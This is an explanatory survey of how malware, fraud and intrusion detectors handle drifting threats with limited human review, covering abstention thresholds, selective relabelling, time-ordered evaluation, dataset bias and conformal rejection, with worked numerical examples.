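# Abstention and selective relabelling under a fixed review budget when threats drift

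## How a detector and a team of reviewers share the work

Organisations that look for malware, payment fraud or abusive posts receive far more cases than people could examine, so a classifier, called the detector, makes most of the decisions. It scores each incoming case and labels it harmful or benign. Human reviewers label some of the cases that the detector cannot settle, and engineers later use those labels to train its next version. The review budget is the number of cases that reviewers can label in a given period. It is usually tiny compared with the number of incoming cases, and it does not grow when attacks increase.

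*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021) describes this division of labour from the standpoint of the travel site Booking.com. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same cycle of labelling, detection, human review and auditing for online abuse, and notes that the volume of cases often overwhelms the reviewers. Drift is any change over time in the distribution of cases or in the relation between cases and labels. It makes the arrangement hard to run, and harder to prove anything about, because nearly every step relies on future cases resembling past ones.

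### One case from score to retraining

When a customer pays for a hotel room, the detector turns data about the payment (amount, card, device, account history) into a score. A higher score means the payment more closely resembles past fraud, and the detector flags every payment that scores above a threshold the operator has chosen. The false negative rate is the share of harmful cases that the detector misses, and the false positive rate is the share of benign cases that it flags. Recall is the share of harmful cases that it catches, or one minus the false negative rate. Lowering the threshold increases recall but also produces more false positives.

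With a single threshold, the detector must give a verdict on every payment. Many systems instead leave a middle band in which the detector gives no automatic verdict. This is abstention. Much of the literature calls it rejection, meaning that the system rejects its own prediction, not the payment. A referral is a case on which the detector abstains and that goes to human reviewers. *Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) presents such a system for malware, which quarantines doubtful apps until an expert has looked at them.

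Coverage is the share of cases on which the detector gives an automatic verdict, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. Widening the middle band lowers coverage. It should also lower selective risk, but only if the band contains the cases that the detector gets wrong. That depends on the confidence ranking, which orders cases from those the detector most likely has right to those it most likely has wrong. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, distinguish this ranking from calibration, which is the agreement between numerical confidence and accuracy. A detector that is right on 92% of cases and assigns 92% confidence to every case is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for choosing referrals because it is the same for every case.

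When a detector is confident but wrong, the error is silent because the system never refers the case to a reviewer. Such errors are not rare. Herzog and colleagues compared sixteen confidence scores on Android apps from July 2022 to December 2024, and none placed more than a third of a month's errors, on average, among the 400 cases it ranked as most uncertain. Picking 400 cases at random would have caught about 12%, so the scores were somewhat informative, but a team reviewing 400 cases a month would still have missed most errors.

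If the detector refers the hotel payment, an investigator decides whether it was fraud, which takes anywhere from minutes to days according to Tax and colleagues. The case then enters the training data with its new label. Selective relabelling means choosing which cases receive a human label and updating the detector with those labels. When an algorithm chooses the cases, machine-learning researchers call it active learning.

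Other labels arrive without a reviewer, for instance when a card issuer reports a theft, but these reports take days or weeks. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that the operators of one real fraud system had verified only 30% of compromised cards within a day. If the system blocks a payment automatically, nobody finds out whether it was fraudulent. One of the two online merchants in *ARMS* (2020), a study of rule systems for fraud, had about fourteen times as many automatically declined payments as confirmed frauds. Training on those declined payments as if they were fraud would create a feedback loop, since the detector would learn from its own decisions.

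The loop can improve detection considerably even with few reviewers. In *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection*, Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2015) replayed two and a half years of files from VirusTotal, a site that runs many antivirus products on whatever its users submit, and retrained their detector every week. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, it caught 72% of malware without reviewers, 77% with ten reviews a day and 89% with eighty. The reviews were simulated using the results of antivirus scans made at least eight months after each file first appeared. When the simulated reviewers were given a realistic error rate, missing 10% of malware and labelling 5% of benign files as malware, detection with eighty reviews a day fell to 82%. The files date from 2012 to 2014, so the figures are a poor guide to present malware, but later systems use the same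 mechanism.

### A day with a million cases

In an invented example, a service receives 1,000,000 cases a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its detector has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, so it flags 950 harmful cases and misses 50. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 benign cases, or 9,990. Fewer than one in eleven of the 10,940 flags is correct, because harmful cases are so rare that even a small error rate on benign cases produces far more false flags than there are harmful cases.

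Reviewers can label 2,000 cases a day. If they pick at random from the 10,940 flagged cases, of which 950 are harmful, they will review about 174 harmful cases (2,000 × 950 / 10,940). A useful ranking of the flagged cases would raise that number, and a perfect one would let them review all 950.

The other 8,940 flags contain about 776 harmful cases, and the operator needs a rule for them. Blocking them all turns away about 8,160 benign cases. Allowing them all lets 826 harmful cases through, including the 50 that the detector never flagged. Coverage is 99.8% either way. Selective risk is about 0.8% if the operator blocks them and 0.08% if the operator allows them, so allowing them looks ten times better on this measure even though it lets through five in six harmful cases. When harmful cases are this rare, selective risk should be reported with the false negative rate.

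If the attackers change something that lowers recall to 80%, the detector flags 800 harmful cases instead of 950. The table compares this day with the original one and with a day on which the detector works as well as before but fewer attacks arrive.

| | Recall 95% | Recall 80% | Recall 95%, fewer attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful cases | 1,000 | 1,000 | 842 |
| Harmful cases flagged | 950 | 800 | 800 |
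| Benign cases flagged | 9,990 | 9,990 | 9,992 |
| All flags | 10,940 | 10,790 | 10,792 |
| Harmful cases in 2,000 random reviews of flags | 174 | 148 | 148 |
| Harmful cases missed | 50 | 200 | 42 |

Missed cases have quadrupled, while the number of flags has dropped by 1.4%. The daily count of false positives would vary by about 100 in either direction by chance alone, and a rise in the false positive rate from 1% to 1.015% would offset the drop. The number of threats the reviewers find falls more visibly, from 174 to 148, and somebody would notice over a week or two. But the last column shows a scenario that explains this fall equally well, and in which the service is safer than before. Nobody could distinguish the two days using the flags or the reviews of them, because the difference lies among the 989,000 cases that nobody looked at.

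### What changes when threats drift

The detector receives data x about a case whose true label is y. Drift can change the distribution of inputs P(x), the share of harmful cases P(y), or the probability P(y | x) that a case with given data is harmful. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of shift by what stays fixed. In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) does not. In prior probability shift, P(y) changes but the distribution of data within each class does not. In concept shift, P(y | x) changes but P(x) does not.

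Barbero and colleagues give three examples of drift in malware detection. The inputs may change, as when apps start using certain system calls more often. Malware may become more common. Or a new family of malware may appear whose features look identical to those of benign software to the detector, so that features that used to indicate benign software no longer do.

A change in the share of harmful cases affects how often a flag is right. If the harmful cases in the example double to 2,000 and the detector treats each class as before, it flags 1,900 harmful and 9,980 benign cases, and the chance that a flag is right rises from 8.7% to 16%. Any rule that assumes about 9% of flags are real is then out of date, even though the detector and the look of an attack have not changed.

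The fall in recall from 95% to 80% most closely resembles the case of the new malware family. About 150 harmful cases a day have moved to a region of the data where benign cases usually lie. They make up 0.015% of the traffic, so P(x) barely changes. Tax and colleagues point out that until labels arrive, a change in P(y | x) is detectable only if P(x) changes too. In practice it is often very hard to tell how much error each kind of shift has caused, so security researchers tend to call them all "concept drift". Here, "drift" refers to all of them.

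Drift varies in cause as well as form. Adversarial drift is drift that attackers cause by responding to the detector or its reviewers. Tax and colleagues write that a blocked fraudster is likely to modify the attack until it gets through, and then to use the successful version more. Natural drift has causes unrelated to the defence, such as holiday seasons, the Covid-19 pandemic or a redesigned payment page. Natural drift from a new software release tends to be sudden, while adversarial drift in fraud is often gradual. The operator can also cause drift unintentionally. If a better login check stops one type of fraudster, a different population reaches the detector at the later payment stage the next day.

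Natural and adversarial shift are not always easy to tell apart. Herzog and colleagues count the evolution of malware as natural shift, while Barbero and colleagues attribute it to malware writers who profit from evading detection. Both views are defensible, because records of how malware changed seldom show why. The cause matters a good deal for guarantees, since an attacker who responds to the system can look for whatever weakness the last update left.

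### Stationarity and exchangeability

Stationarity here is the assumption that all cases come independently from one unchanging distribution. Exchangeability is weaker, requiring only that every ordering of the cases be equally probable, so that their dates carry no information.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) contains an example that shows how two cases can be exchangeable without being independent. Each case is either harmful or benign. The probability is 1/8 that both are harmful, 1/8 that both are benign, and 3/8 for each order of one harmful and one benign case. Swapping the cases leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the cases are exchangeable. They are not independent, because each is harmful with probability 1/2, but if the first is harmful, the probability that the second is harmful drops to 1/4.

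Exchangeability implies that every case has the same distribution, so drift, which changes the distribution over time, breaks it. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) note this at the start of *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, where they try to do without the assumption. Bursts also break exchangeability, because if one gang sends a hundred near-identical attacks in an afternoon, the order of the cases is informative even when the yearly averages stay the same.

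If benign cases are exchangeable, an operator can set a threshold with a known average false positive rate. Suppose the operator has the scores of 999 past benign cases and sets the threshold at the tenth highest. If a new benign case is exchangeable with these and no two scores tie, it is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 1,000, and it exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top ten. The false positive rate is therefore 1%, averaged over possible samples of past cases, whatever the score distribution and however bad the detector. If benign users have changed their habits since the operator collected the scores, the ranks are no longer equally likely and the 1% rate is no longer guaranteed.

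No comparable argument supports the confidence ranking. Under exchangeability, the operator can expect a ranking that put errors near the bottom last month to do so again, but this doesn't make the ranking good. Retraining relies on a form of the same assumption, since it fits the detector to labels from one period and applies it to a later one. The selection of cases for review also harms retraining, and would do so even if threats did not drift. Miller and colleagues labelled files benign in the training data if neither the antivirus products nor their own detector had flagged them as malicious and no reviewer had seen them, so the detector was trained on some missed malware as examples of harmless software.

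The assumption is easiest to overlook when measuring errors. An error rate from a labelled sample of old cases applies to current cases only if they resemble the sample. Cross-validation, the routine method of testing a classifier, splits the data at random into training and test parts, so the detector can train on attacks newer than those it is tested on.

### Correcting, teaching and measuring

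A review can correct the decision on the current case, improve the detector's decisions on later cases, or help measure how often the detector is wrong. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a fraud system that raises a small, fixed number of alerts a day, each of which both starts an investigation and yields a training label. But the best cases to review for one purpose are often poor cases for another.

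*PairAudit* (Tao and Jiang, 2026), a method for reviewing the output of intrusion detectors, uses reviews only to correct labels. The detector stays frozen, and a review earns one point if it overturns a wrong label and none if it confirms a right one, but it takes a place in the queue either way. Miller and colleagues instead reviewed the files whose labels would most improve the next week's detector, and left the final verdicts to the software. Tax and colleagues describe the conflict between these two aims in a fraud department, where investigators can take the most suspicious cases or the most informative ones.

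Measurement, by contrast, requires a representative sample of the cases in question. Herzog and colleagues decline to estimate the error rate of accepted predictions from the labels that active learning collects, because an algorithm chose those cases for being unusual. When harm is rare, though, a representative sample must be large to contain many harmful cases. If the reviewers in the example did nothing but label 2,000 random cases that the detector had not flagged, they would find one harmful case about every ten days if the detector's recall were 95%, and one every two and a half days if it were 80%. For automatically blocked payments, companies usually use a control group, a share of payments that they always approve, which lets some fraud through.

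## How attacks change over time and how the change is measured

Researchers have usually tested malware detectors by cross-validation, which splits the data into training and test sets at random. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, and a random split puts members of almost every family in both sets. The detector then only has to recognise relatives of programs it was trained on. In use, it would also encounter families that did not exist at training time, so cross-validation leaves out most of the drift. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured how much this inflates the test results of Android malware detectors and proposed rules for a fairer test.

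### Testing in time order

Under the TESSERACT rules, every app in the training data must be older than every app in the test data. Within each test period, malware and benign apps must come from the same dates, because a detector could otherwise tell them apart by the Android functions that existed when they were written. The share of malware in the test data must also be close to its share in the wild. Pendlebury and colleagues chose 10% for Android, based on estimates ranging from 6% to 18.8%. Researchers can choose the share in the training data freely, and raising it increases recall but lowers precision, which is the share of flags that are correct.

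Most scores in this literature are F1 scores, which combine precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). F1 is 1 for a perfect detector and approaches 0 if either precision or recall does.

Pendlebury and colleagues took 129,728 apps from AndroZoo, a research archive. They trained detectors on the apps from 2014 and tested them on the apps from 2015 and 2016. The detectors included Drebin, a linear classifier that uses features such as an app's permissions and the web addresses in its code, and MaMaDroid, which models the order in which an app calls Android functions. In an extended version of the study, also called *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) used 259,230 apps, tested up to 2018 and replaced MaMaDroid with DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses Drebin's features. All the F1 scores below come from data with 10% malware.

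| Detector | Test period | Cross-validation | Time order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 2015–2016 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| MaMaDroid | 2015–2016 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| Drebin | 2015–2018 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| DeepDrebin | 2015–2018 | 0.84 | 0.36 |

A single average over several years says little about when the decline happened, so Pendlebury and colleagues also compute F1 month by month and summarise the curve by its area under time, or AUT. For a measure f with values f(x₁) to f(x_N) in N successive months,

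AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(x_k) + f(x_{k+1})] / 2, summed from k = 1 to N − 1.

The area under time (AUT) is the average height of the line that joins the monthly scores. If F1 is 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in three successive months, the AUT is (0.8 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.7. A detector that scores 0.7 every month has the same AUT, but an operator would much prefer it in the fourth month because the first detector's score has been falling. The monthly curve is therefore still worth reporting.

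Testing in time order also changed which detector looked best. MaMaDroid had the best published scores, with its developers reporting an F1 of up to 0.99 on data that was 86% malware. But the deep-learning detector did best over the two test years, with an AUT of 0.64 against 0.58 for Drebin, though Drebin was ahead for the first few months. Drebin came out ahead in the longer comparison by Kan and colleagues. That study also cut the detectors' inputs to the 10,000 most important features, so the longer period may not be the only reason.

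### When harmful cases become rarer

The rule about the share of malware matters as much as the rule about dates. When Pendlebury and colleagues kept the time order but made both the training and test data 90% malware, Drebin's F1 rose from 0.58 to 0.94 and MaMaDroid's from 0.32 to 0.96. Flagging every app in such a test would score 0.95. The higher scores come from how F1 is calculated when most apps are malware, and they would hide almost any amount of drift.

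The invented service with 1,000,000 cases a day shows the same effect in the other direction. In the table, recall stays at 95% and the false positive rate at 1%, and only the number of harmful cases changes.

| Harmful cases per day | Harmful cases flagged | Benign cases flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% | 0.16 |
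| 500 | 475 | 9,995 | 4.5% | 0.09 |
| 100 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 0.02 |

If attacks halve from 1,000 to 500 a day, precision roughly halves, and a random review of 2,000 flagged cases finds about 91 harmful ones instead of 174. A manager who watched only precision or F1 would conclude that the detector was failing.

The first row has the malware share of the Android benchmarks. A detector with an F1 of 0.93 there would score 0.16 at this service even without drift, so benchmark scores do not apply where harm is rarer. Kan and colleagues warn against treating a 10% malware share as universal even for Android. Most software downloads on desktop computers are malware.

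### Why detectors decline

Chow, Kan and colleagues (2023), in *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers*, traced one decline in performance to its causes. They used the apps from 2014 to 2018 on which Barbero and colleagues had tested their quarantine system, kept the five largest malware families, and trained a linear classifier on the first six months. For each later month, they split the apps in half, trained an "oracle" classifier on the original training data plus one half, and compared it with the original classifier on the other half. A large gap meant the month contained something the original training data lacked. To see whether benign apps contributed to the gap, they also trained an oracle on the original data plus only the malware from the added half.

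The two oracles performed almost equally well, so changes in benign apps explained little of the decline. Most of the decline came from two malware families, Dnotua and Airpush. Dnotua did not occur in the first six months and became common only from month 31. Adding Dnotua apps from months 31 to 36 to the training data restored much of the lost detection. Airpush had been in the training data from the start, but its later versions looked different.

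Chow and colleagues then trained a classifier on one family at a time, using the first six months in which the family appeared in quantity, and measured the share of that family's later apps it caught. Recall was 100% for Revmob, 99% for Dnotua, 84% for Dowgin, 51% for Airpush and 37% for Kuguo. Revmob apps kept contacting web addresses that contained the family's name, which made them easy to recognise years later. A classifier trained only on Dowgin caught 94% of Kuguo, far more than the one trained on early Kuguo, but only 1% of Dnotua. A family's resemblance to the training data is therefore a better guide to how much trouble it will cause than whether its name is new.

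Some of the features that helped the oracle were probably fragile. One of the most useful for catching Dnotua was the presence of a Google tool for web tracking and advertising, which appeared in 89% of Dnotua apps and 39% of benign ones. The tool is not malicious, and a malware writer could drop it without losing anything essential.

*Is It Overkill?* reports that a malware detector retrained on recent apps can keep up with new malware about as well with old features as with new ones. Chen, Zhang and colleagues retrained a neural network every month from 2015 to 2021 on the preceding three months of Android apps. One version could choose new features each time, while the other kept the 20,000 features selected in the first quarter of 2015. The two versions' F1 curves almost coincided, even though the number of distinct features in the data had grown from about 100,000 to 3.6 million and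 only about 2,100 of the original 20,000 still occurred in any app by the end. Retraining on fresh examples let the network learn how malware now used the old features, and without it F1 declined.

This result is encouraging for teams that can supply fresh labels, but Chen and colleagues assumed accurate labels for every app in the training window. The result held with a quarter of the training data, which is still far more than most review teams could label. New features began to help in detectors that updated themselves with less accurate labels.

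Labels can also change while the software stays the same. Research datasets usually count a file as malware when enough antivirus products on VirusTotal detect it, and the products may add or withdraw detections later. Until enough of them detect a new piece of malware, a test counts a detector's correct alert on it as a false positive. Pendlebury and colleagues ended their dataset in December 2016 partly for this reason, since Miller and colleagues had found that detections settle after about a year. Drift measurements that rely on antivirus labels are therefore about a year behind the present.

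### Drift that a dataset creates or hides

The TESSERACT rules leave researchers much freedom in choosing which apps to test on. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) compared two collections of Android apps, APIGraph and Transcendent, that follow the rules and both cover 2014 to 2018. All five detectors they tested scored higher on APIGraph. In Transcendent, new malware families steadily replaced those of 2014, while APIGraph showed no clear trend. Since both collections cover the same years, the difference must come at least partly from how researchers picked the apps.

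One such choice was APIGraph's malware threshold of 15 antivirus detections, which excluded apps that fewer products detected. Chow and colleagues rebuilt the dataset with lower thresholds and tested HCC, a detector that uses malware families to separate the two classes. Over the last 18 months, its AUT was 0.84 on the original data, 0.79 at a threshold of four and 0.68 at a threshold of two. Apps that most antivirus products recognise are probably easier for any detector, so a strict threshold can make malware look more stable than it is. However, changing the threshold on Transcendent made no clear difference to the average yearly AUT.

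The source of the apps can distort scores much more. Nearly all of APIGraph's benign apps are in Google Play, but most of its malware comes from VirusShare, a separate malware archive. To test the effect of such a mixture, Chow and colleagues trained HCC on benign apps from Google Play and malware from other markets. It reached an F1 of 0.94 on test data with the same split, but F1 fell to 0.08 when they swapped the markets in the test data. The detector had mostly learned to tell the markets apart. This doesn't help it detect malware, but its scores can look very stable as long as benign apps and malware keep coming from the same separate sources.

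Transcendent dates an app by a timestamp in its code, which attackers can alter and which Android's development tools have removed by default since 2016. Even a correct timestamp shows only when the app was created, and industry partners told Chow and colleagues that they still saw malware circulating years after it first appeared. Using the date an app was uploaded to Google Play places returning malware in the month when users could install it, rather than when it was created.

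Chow and colleagues drew new samples for the years covered by Transcendent, first from AndroZoo as it stood in 2019 and then from the archive as it stood in 2025. In the samples from the 2025 archive, more of the malware from 2017 and 2018 belonged to families already present in 2014. Sampling later therefore made the turnover of families look slower, even though the years studied were the same.

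The choice of training year can change which detector scores higher. Chow and colleagues trained detectors on each year of the Transcendent dataset from 2014 to 2017 and tested them on the following year. Drebin's AUT was 0.71, 0.75, 0.63 and 0.80. MalScan, which analyses the graph of calls between an app's functions, scored 0.45, 0.42, 0.53 and 0.83. A study that used only the last split would have ranked MalScan above Drebin. They recommend reporting the mean and standard deviation of AUT over successive splits.

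They built the Hypercube dataset to avoid these problems. All its apps come from Google Play and have upload dates. An app counts as malware if at least two antivirus products detect it. A statistical formula sets the minimum number of malware samples, and there are nine benign apps for each one. For 2021 to 2023, this gave 19,645 malicious and 176,805 benign apps. On datasets built this way, HCC had a mean AUT of only 0.46. It scored 0.60 with the same amount of malware but fewer benign apps, which raised malware's share of the data to 42%. *More Is Never Less* (2026), which uses an extended release of Hypercube with 224,965 apps up to 2024, calls it the least biased public dataset for Android malware detection.

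Hypercube is probably the best evidence available that drift is still severe. Herzog and colleagues updated their detectors every month, yet F1 still fell steeply from month to month on Hypercube. It fell mildly on Transcendent and not at all on APIGraph or AndroZoo. But a low AUT alone does not show that drift is fast, because apps that only two antivirus products detect may be hard to classify in any month, and some may not be malware. The sampling method can also under-represent rare families, and the 10% malware share is based on an estimate from 2019.

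Evidence from outside Android suggests slower change. Kan and colleagues found less pronounced drift in Windows programs and PDF files. Chen and colleagues saw F1 drop by 17% after the first month of 2018 on EMBER, a collection of Windows programs, but its creators had deliberately included harder malware in the 2018 portion. *Detecting and Explaining Malware Family Evolution Using Rule-Based Drift Analysis* (2026) reports that a 2012 study by Singh and colleagues found negligible drift in one type of feature, pairs of consecutive machine instructions. How fast malware appears to change depends heavily on which malware researchers collect and how they represent it for the detector.

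### Distribution shift and evasion in network traffic

None of these datasets shows how a detector would cope with attackers who alter an attack to get past it. Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, tested network intrusion detectors against both altered attacks and a change in the data. They compared XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, with RoBERTa, a language model they fine-tuned on network records written out as text. The records came from two networks, one set up in Australia and the other in Canada, with almost entirely different kinds of attack. They drew 50,000 benign and 50,000 attack records from each network so that a difference in the share of attacks could not affect the comparison.

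XGBoost and RoBERTa were statistically tied on records from the network they had trained on. On the other network, XGBoost's F1 was 15 points higher than RoBERTa's, and its balanced accuracy was 25 points higher. Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on attacks and on benign traffic. When Atif and Ali altered attack records to evade detection, RoBERTa's F1 was about 17 points higher than XGBoost's at a medium strength of alteration, and both detectors' false positive rates stayed below 1%.

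RoBERTa flagged 78% of benign traffic on the new network. Its F1 understated this failure because half the test records are attacks, and flagging every record in such a test gives an F1 of 0.67. At the service with a million cases a day, the same false positive rate would produce about 779,000 false flags.

Before the comparison, Atif and Ali had removed features that might identify the machines in a network instead of the attacks. One was a counter in each packet that depends on the sender's operating system and its distance from the receiver. In the Australian data, different machines had generated the benign and the attack traffic, so a model could use the counter to tell the two apart. Removing it left F1 on the other network at 0.05, and removing packet lengths as well lowered it to 0.03. F1 rose to 0.81 only after they dropped three more features. F1 on the original network stayed at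 about 0.997 throughout, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

The experiment is good evidence that one kind of robustness does not imply another, but weaker evidence about which model to choose. Atif and Ali chose the feature set by its score on the other network, which probably inflates the transfer results. RoBERTa received feature names as well as values, while XGBoost received only values, which may explain part of RoBERTa's advantage under evasion. Atif and Ali also tested a shift between two networks, not change on one network over time. For change over time, they cite an earlier experiment by Bui, Boffa and colleagues, who split one network's traffic by date so that the later part contained new attacks. The weighted accuracy of BERT, a similar language model, fell from 98% to 79% in the most favourable configuration.

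## When to withhold a prediction

A detector whose accuracy falls from month to month does less harm if it withholds the verdicts it is most likely to get wrong. It selects these verdicts by ranking them by confidence, but drift can make both the verdicts and the ranking less accurate. The number to withhold depends on how harmful errors are and how much work reviews take.

### The costs of missing, blocking and reviewing

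Suppose a case is harmful with probability p. Allowing it costs C_miss if it is harmful and nothing otherwise, so the expected cost is p × C_miss. Blocking it costs C_alarm if it is benign, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_alarm. Sending it to a reviewer who always finds the right answer costs C_review. Referral is the cheapest choice when C_review is lower than both expected costs, which happens when

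C_review / C_miss < p < 1 − C_review / C_alarm.

This is Chow's rule for two classes. Chow (1957), who is not the Chow of *Drift Forensics*, was designing machines that read printed characters, and gave a weight to each type of error, to rejection and to correct recognition. If both errors have weight 1 and a review has weight c, the referral band runs from c to 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with c = 0.2, the detector only has to determine whether p is above 80% or below 20%, not its exact value. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) derives the two thresholds for errors with unequal weights.

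If a miss incurs a loss of 100, a false alarm 1 and a review 0.5, referring a case for review minimises expected loss when the probability of harm is between 0.5 / 100 = 0.5% and 1 − 0.5 / 1 = 50%.

| Probability of harm | Cost of allowing | Cost of blocking | Cost of review | Saved by review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.50 | nothing |
| 0.8% | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 1% | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
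| 20% | 20 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 60% | 60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | nothing |

Without reviewers, the operator would block every case with a probability of harm above 1/101, or about 1%, because misses are so much worse than false alarms. A review is most valuable at that threshold, where blocking and allowing have the same expected loss. A case with a 49% chance of harm is barely worth a review, even though the detector's output is almost as uncertain as possible, because blocking it has an expected loss of only 0.51. Many systems refer the cases nearest to 50% first, which is the right order only if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad.

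The example also assumes perfect reviewers. The simulated reviewers in Miller and colleagues' study missed 10% of malware and wrongly flagged 5% of benign files. With those error rates, a referral costs 0.5 + 0.1 × 100p + 0.05 × (1 − p), and the band shrinks to between 0.6% and 4.1%. Above 4.1%, blocking the case costs less than referring it, because reviewers would let through one harmful case in ten.

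### How a fixed budget sets the price of a review

The invented service with 1,000,000 cases a day can review only 2,000 of them, however many Chow's rule would refer. It does best by reviewing the 2,000 cases where the better automatic verdict has the highest expected loss. With the losses above, these are the cases with the highest values of min(100p, 1 − p). The operator can find them by raising the loss assigned to a review above its actual value of 0.5 until the number of referrals fits the budget. The case counts below are invented.

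| Price of a review | Referral band | Cases in the band |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% to 50% | 12,000 |
| 0.8 | 0.8% to 20% | 5,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.9% to 10% | 2,000 |

At a price of 0.9, the system allows cases with a threat probability between 0.5% and 0.9% and blocks those between 10% and 50%, although reviewing any of them would have cost less than the automatic verdict. One more review a day would save about 0.9 and cost 0.5, for a net gain of about 0.4. If an attack doubles the number of cases in the band, the price rises again, and some kinds of cases that reviewers handled before the attack get automatic verdicts.

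To minimise total cost with at most B reviews, an operator can add a charge λ to every referral and choose λ so that B cases are still referred. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves a general version of this equivalence for three problems: minimising total cost when each rejection has a cost, minimising selective risk at a required coverage, and maximising coverage at a permitted selective risk. In all three, an optimal system accepts verdicts whose expected loss is below some threshold and rejects those above it, with a random choice at the threshold if necessary. The result holds even if the detector is poor, as long as the operator knows the true expected loss of each verdict. A cap on referrals also requires less information than a full set of costs, because it needs only the costs of the two errors, as *MOBA* (2019) notes.

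But the threshold that meets a cap depends on the distribution of cases, so the operator has to estimate it. Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi (2019), in *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate*, estimate it from unlabelled cases and leave a safety margin so that the referral rate stays under the cap with high probability. The margin is √(72 log(4m) / m) for m unlabelled cases. With a million cases this is 3.3 percentage points, but the budget of 2,000 reviews is only 0.2% of the service's daily cases. Shrinking the margin to 0.2 points would take about 380 million cases. Such worst-case bounds are usually far too pessimistic, and a threshold set by counting past scores would come much closer to the cap. Either estimate is useful only if later cases come from the same distribution.

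Errors in the probabilities are more serious. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Drift produces such errors. If a new malware family resembles harmless apps, the detector may assign an app a 0.1% probability of being malware when the true probability is 60%. Chow's rule then allows the app without review, at an expected loss of 60.

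### Measuring a confidence ranking

The risk-coverage curve shows how well a score separates right verdicts from wrong ones. To draw it, an evaluator ranks the verdicts from most to least confident and computes the selective risk of the top verdict, the top two, and so on up to all n. With a good score, the curve starts near zero and rises as coverage grows, while with an uninformative score it stays flat, on average, at the detector's overall error rate.

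The area under the risk-coverage curve, AURC, is the average of these n error rates:

AURC = (1/n) × Σ R(k/n), summed from k = 1 to n,

where R(k/n) is the error rate among the k most confident verdicts. Even a perfect ranking has a positive area if the detector makes any errors. The excess area, E-AURC, therefore subtracts the area for the best possible order of the same verdicts, with all the right ones ahead of all the wrong ones.

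Suppose a detector gives four verdicts and one is wrong. If the wrong one ranks last, the four error rates are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, the AURC is 0.06 and the excess is zero. If the wrong one ranks first, the rates are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, the AURC is 0.52 and the excess is 0.46. Accuracy is 75% in both cases. The excess area weights silent errors heavily because an error at the top of the ranking is accepted at every level of coverage.

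E-AURC still depends partly on how often the detector is wrong, so Herzog and colleagues recommend reading it alongside F1. It also weights all coverage levels equally, as if the operator chose one at random. An operator who can review only a small share of cases will never use most of those levels, and can learn more from the share of errors among the cases that reviewers can label.

Better calibration would not improve a bad ranking, because recalibration usually applies an increasing function to the confidence values. Confidences of 99% and 95% might become 80% and 70%, but their order stays the same, and so does the risk-coverage curve. Recalibrating malware and benign verdicts separately, each with an increasing function, can change how the two groups interleave but not the order within each group. A malicious app that looks more harmless than most harmless apps therefore stays near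 the top of the benign verdicts. Calibration still matters for Chow's rule with known costs, because limits such as 0.5% and 50% are meaningful only if the probabilities are right.

### Conformal rejection in Transcend and Transcendent

Transcend (Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues, 2017) and Transcendent, the quarantine system of Barbero and colleagues, decide whether to reject a prediction by comparing the new app with past apps of the class the detector assigned it. This comparison comes from conformal prediction, which uses the rank of a new case among past ones, as in the earlier example of a threshold set from 999 benign cases. The procedure has four steps.

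1. The operator sets aside some labelled apps as a calibration set and trains the classifier on the others.
2. A nonconformity measure assigns each app a number for how poorly it fits a class. It can come from the classifier's own decision score, in which case an app far on the benign side of the boundary fits the malware class poorly.
3. When the classifier labels a new app malicious, the system counts the malware in the calibration set that fits the malware class no better than the new app does. If 3 of 99 apps do, the new app's p-value is (3 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 4%. The p-value for the assigned class is the app's credibility.
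4. The system withholds the verdict if credibility is below the threshold for that class. Transcendent chooses the thresholds using the labels of the calibration set. According to Herzog and colleagues, its experiments looked for the thresholds with the highest F1 on accepted apps at a rejection rate below 15%.

A classifier would score the calibration apps too favourably if it had trained on them. Leaving out one app at a time and retraining would avoid this but would require one training run per app. Transcendent has variants that need fewer runs. Its inductive evaluator divides the labelled apps into, say, five folds, trains on four and calibrates on the fifth. The cross-conformal evaluator does this five times with a different calibration fold each time, then takes a majority vote for the verdict and the median of the p-values.

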